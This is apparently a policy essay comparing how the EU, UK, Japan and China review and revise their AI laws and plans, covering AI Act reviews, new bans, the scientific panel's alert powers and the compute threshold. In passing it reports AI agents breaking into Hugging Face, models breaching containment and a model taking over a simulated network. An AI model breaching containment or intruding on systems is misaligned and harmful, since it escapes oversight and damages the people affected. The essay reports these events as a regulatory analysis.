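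The delay will make the 2028 reviews harder because officials will have to judge whether the Act covers the right areas when they have little experience of enforcing it. Under the original schedule, the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied for two years by the time the Commission reported on the high-risk areas. They will now have applied for eight months, and the rules for products will start on the day the report is due.

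### The first yearly review

The European Commission finished its first yearly review under the AI Act on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act came into force. According to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials consulted national governments, ran a public consultation and searched the OECD's database of AI incidents.

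Most of the governments that responded thought it was too early to change the EU AI Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses. The bans had applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them would not apply until August 2026. The public consultation drew 547 responses. Just over 10% proposed new bans, and around 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, so it is hard to tell how much support the lists had.

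The database contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and officials examined about 30% in detail. The database relies mostly on news reports, so it probably misses many small, common failures.

The incident data were also nearly a year old when the report came out, and predated Claude Mythos Preview by more than ten months. Even with newer data, test results would have counted for little, because officials set aside hypothetical incidents. UK AISI's finding that a model could take over a simulated network would probably not have counted, since no real company suffered damage.

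This is a reasonable standard for a ban, because a ban can deprive people of a useful product. But it makes the yearly review a poor way to give early warnings. During the consultation, one government suggested banning AI systems intended to create or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk and marked it for monitoring.

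### How two new bans got into the law

The review found one probable gap. The Act did not ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Its bans on manipulation did not apply, because these systems harm people without manipulating them into doing anything.

Legislators had already begun to close this gap. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the new bans. The Council introduced them in its negotiating position of March 2026, and the Parliament included a similar ban in its own. The Parliament and Council approved the final text in June, and the bans took effect on 2 December.

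The Omnibus cites the yearly review when it explains the bans. But the Council had acted two months before the Commission published its findings, so the review probably supported the decision more than it caused it. The change took about nine months from the Council's position, which is quick for EU legislation, partly because a bill to amend the Act was already under way. A similar finding in 2027 might come when there is no such bill, and the Commission would then have to start with a new proposal.

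### When the scientific panel can raise an alert

The Act provides a faster route for general-purpose models. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office and national authorities. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires written reasons and a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes.

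After an alert the Commission may demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. It can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, even if its developer used less computing power than the Act's threshold.

The Commission published the panel's rules in March 2025 but did not appoint its members, who serve two-year terms, until June 2026. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission could not yet open a formal investigation because its enforcement powers over these models did not begin until 2 August.

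The panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work up to 23 November and mentions no alert. The panel has probably not sent one, although the Commission might keep an alert confidential.

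The questions show that the panel can be useful without an alert. But they came more than two months after the break-in, by which time the companies had published their own accounts. In late November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

### The $10^{25}$ threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it for potential misuse, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. *Article 51* lets the European Commission amend the threshold at any time through a delegated act, but none of the reviews in Article 112 specifically requires the Commission to reconsider it.

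The official text of 27 July 2026 left the threshold unchanged. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note that listed a review of the threshold as a priority and postponed work on other criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

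A fixed threshold for training compute covers more models as training runs grow. If the largest runs grew fourfold each year (an assumed rate), they would be 64 times as large after three years. A threshold that at first covered only the most capable models would then cover many ordinary ones, and the AI Office would have to divide its staff among them.

Raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ would shorten the list, but it could exempt an efficient model with dangerous skills. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, so a higher threshold combined with more designations would probably direct its attention better. Companies might not welcome this, because a developer can calculate before training whether its model will pass $10^{25}$ operations, but not whether a panel of scientists will find the finished model worrying.

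The Act can also adapt through its code of practice, a voluntary document that details how developers can comply. Uuk (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that legislators deliberately left these details out of the law. He also points out that negotiators added rules for general-purpose models while the Act was a draft, after groups including his own, the Future of Life Institute, had identified the gap in 2021. The code is easier to revise than the law, but developers can refuse to sign it, as Meta has done.

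### Europe's other plan

The EU guides research and investment through a separate document, the Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission and national governments published it in December 2018. They agreed to write national AI strategies and aimed to raise public and private investment in AI to more than €20 billion a year over the following decade.

The Commission published a revised plan in April 2021, on the same day as its proposal for the AI Act. The new version put more emphasis on carrying out joint projects and added actions for sectors including health, robotics and agriculture. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, criticised the plan's investment targets as vague and unchanged since 2018. By then, language models had made the largest AI projects far more expensive.

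In October 2025 the Commission's Apply AI Strategy promised an observatory to track AI trends and measure AI's effects in different sectors. The observatory could help officials see whether hospitals or factories are slow to adopt AI and decide where to spend money. It would be less useful for forecasting AI capabilities, because a hospital may adopt a system years after a laboratory first shows that it works.

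### Britain's fifty recommendations

In July 2024 the British government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chairs the state research agency ARIA, to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government published his 50 recommendations on 13 January 2025, along with a response in which it agreed to act on all of them.

For example, Clifford proposed that Britain expand its public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. Ministers agreed, and in July 2025 they published a computing roadmap that repeated the goal. The proposal went from an adviser's report to a government programme in about six months, less time than NAIAC took to publish its first report after its members were appointed.

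Clifford had advantages that few advisory bodies have. Ministers had chosen him, they wanted a plan for economic growth, and officials could discuss the proposals with him before publication. When ministers accept a report in full on the day they publish it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it influenced them greatly or contained few ideas they disliked.

The government published a progress report a year later and counted most of the actions as complete. Parliament can use such reports to check whether departments have kept their promises, but not whether those promises still make sense. A twentyfold increase in computing power could be too much or too little by 2030, depending on how efficient AI becomes and how many researchers need the computing power.

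The action plan recommended continued support for UK AISI and a team to follow new AI capabilities and uses across government. However, no law requires ministers to revise the plan when either finds something important. UK AISI's work has influenced the government's scenarios and its warning to businesses about cyberattacks, but neither the scenarios nor the warning changed any of the plan's 50 recommendations. The institute's findings seem to have affected the government's advice to others more than its own plans.

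### Japan's yearly plan

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act created an AI Strategic Headquarters and required the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan. The prime minister leads the headquarters, and all cabinet ministers are members. A panel of outside experts advises it, and a separate AI Safety Institute works on methods for evaluating models.

Japan's cabinet approved the country's first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The plan covers AI's use, development and trustworthiness, and how people will work alongside it. Because the technology changes so quickly, the government intends to revise the plan every year for the time being, with the first revision due by the end of 2026. That is much more often than the science plan that draws on NISTEP's surveys, which is renewed every five years.

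Estimates such as UK AISI's for cyber tasks can change within months, so revising a plan every year suits the evidence better than revising it less often. It also gives advisers a regular deadline. But ministries may treat the revision as an annual request for new projects and leave the plan's assumptions about AI unchanged. Japan could reduce this risk by publishing, with each revision, what its experts had expected a year earlier and what happened.

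Japan has acted faster when its leaders considered the matter urgent, and in 2023 public attention sped up its work more than any review date did. The government had published an AI strategy in 2019 and updated it in 2021 and 2022. After ChatGPT changed the political debate, it convened a new AI Strategy Council in May 2023, which produced a first list of issues within about two weeks.

Japan's AI Promotion Act does not impose fines on companies, so a yearly revision can change what the government funds or recommends without changing what companies must do to avoid a penalty. This makes frequent revision easier than it would be under the EU's AI Act.

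### China's staged targets

China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan set targets for three dates:

| By | Position in AI | Core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's leaders | More than 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs, with some technologies leading the world | More than 400 billion yuan |
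| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan |

Officials can use these stages to check progress, but the targets are mostly for industry size and national rank. A country can meet a target for industry output by selling more cameras and speakers with simple AI in them. "Level with the world's leaders" would be a better test of capability if the plan included a way to measure it.

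The 2017 plan also called for yearly and mid-term evaluations, and for officials to adjust projects as they met their targets or the technology changed. In November 2017 the government set up an advisory committee of 27 experts under Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former university president, to study long-term questions and advise on major decisions. On paper, China has a fuller system for revising its plan than the United States does.

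China's government does not routinely publish the committee's advice or the evaluations, so foreign researchers cannot tell whether the experts warned of a problem, whether officials listened, or which projects they ended. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Communist Party created in 2023 to direct science policy, publishes even less. Some advice also reaches leaders informally. In January 2025, for example, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's annual work report.

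China's published policies show changes in priorities. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 listed AI first among frontier technologies for research. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. It aims for use of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan then called for full implementation of AI Plus, and the national legislature adopted the plan in March 2026.

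In this case China's leaders changed the policy first and wrote it into the five-year plan afterwards, so they evidently don't have to wait for a new plan to respond to AI. The public record doesn't show what convinced them. It could have been an expert finding, the success of Chinese models or the need for economic growth.

### The four designs side by side

| | EU | UK | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
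| Who assesses capability | AI Office and scientific panel | UK AISI, though an outside adviser wrote the plan | Expert panel and AI Safety Institute | Expert committee and ministries, mostly in private |
| What triggers a revision | Dates in the Act, new legislation, or an alert about one model | Ministers' choice | A yearly cycle | Target dates, five-year plans, leaders' decisions |
| How often | From every year to every four years | No fixed interval | Every year for now | Every five years, with evaluations in between |
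| Who decides | The Commission on some details, Parliament and Council on the rest | Ministers | Cabinet | State Council and Party leaders; the legislature adopts five-year plans |
| A recent change | Two bans added, high-risk rules postponed (2026) | 50 recommendations taken forward (2025) | First plan under the new act (2025) | AI Plus in the five-year plan (2026) |
| Main public reason | Sexual deepfakes; late standards | Economic growth and better public services | Slow adoption and low investment | Economic growth and technological strength |

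The last row matters most for judging these systems. Governments revised their plans in response to visible harm, missed deadlines and economic competition. None publicly cited a measured change in what frontier models can do.

### Acting before the next review

All four governments can change course between scheduled reviews, but only the EU lets outside scientists begin a formal process themselves. If 31 members of the panel agree that a model is dangerous, the panel sends the AI Office a reasoned alert, whether or not the Commission wants one. This design is the best of the four for handling findings about a particular model, but it is much less useful for findings about the whole field. If the panel concluded that AI would soon do most laboratory work, for example, it could tell the AI Office, but no rule would require anyone to revise the Coordinated Plan.

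British ministers and Chinese leaders can act on any kind of finding within days. They can move faster than the EU when they are interested, but may do nothing when they are not. Japan's yearly cycle offers some protection against neglect, because officials must consider whether to revise the plan each year even if leaders show no interest. This makes Japan's design the most promising for a national research plan, although it is too new to have shown results.

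A government could combine the two approaches by revising its plan every year and letting its testing institute or advisers request an earlier revision. It could prevent constant requests by agreeing beforehand on what would trigger one. For example, ministers might have to reply publicly within 60 days if a measured doubling time fell by half, or if a model completed a task that planners had not expected until 2030.

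### What frequent revision costs

Doctoral students and research groups usually need several years to finish a project. If a ministry rewrites its priorities every December, a four-year project could face three revisions before it ends. Researchers may respond by choosing short, safe projects or by describing the same work in whatever terms are fashionable that year.

The EU's high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which postponed them, came into force only six days earlier, on 27 July. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money more than a year before they needed to, which left them worse off than companies that had gambled on a delay. This gives companies less reason to prepare early for the new date.

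The EU had good reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow did not exist. The delay came from problems implementing the law, not from new findings about AI. But a change prompted by a capability finding would create the same difficulty if officials announced it days before a deadline.

Governments can limit these costs by updating the evidence more often than the rules. The AI Act already allows this, since the Commission must review the Act's lists every year but does not have to amend them. A research ministry could publish a new assessment each year, apply any new priorities only to new grants, and let existing projects finish under the old ones. Governments could also give companies a fixed notice period before a changed threshold applies. An emergency power over a single dangerous model could be exempt from that notice period, because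 a model that can already break into networks may do harm before the period ends.
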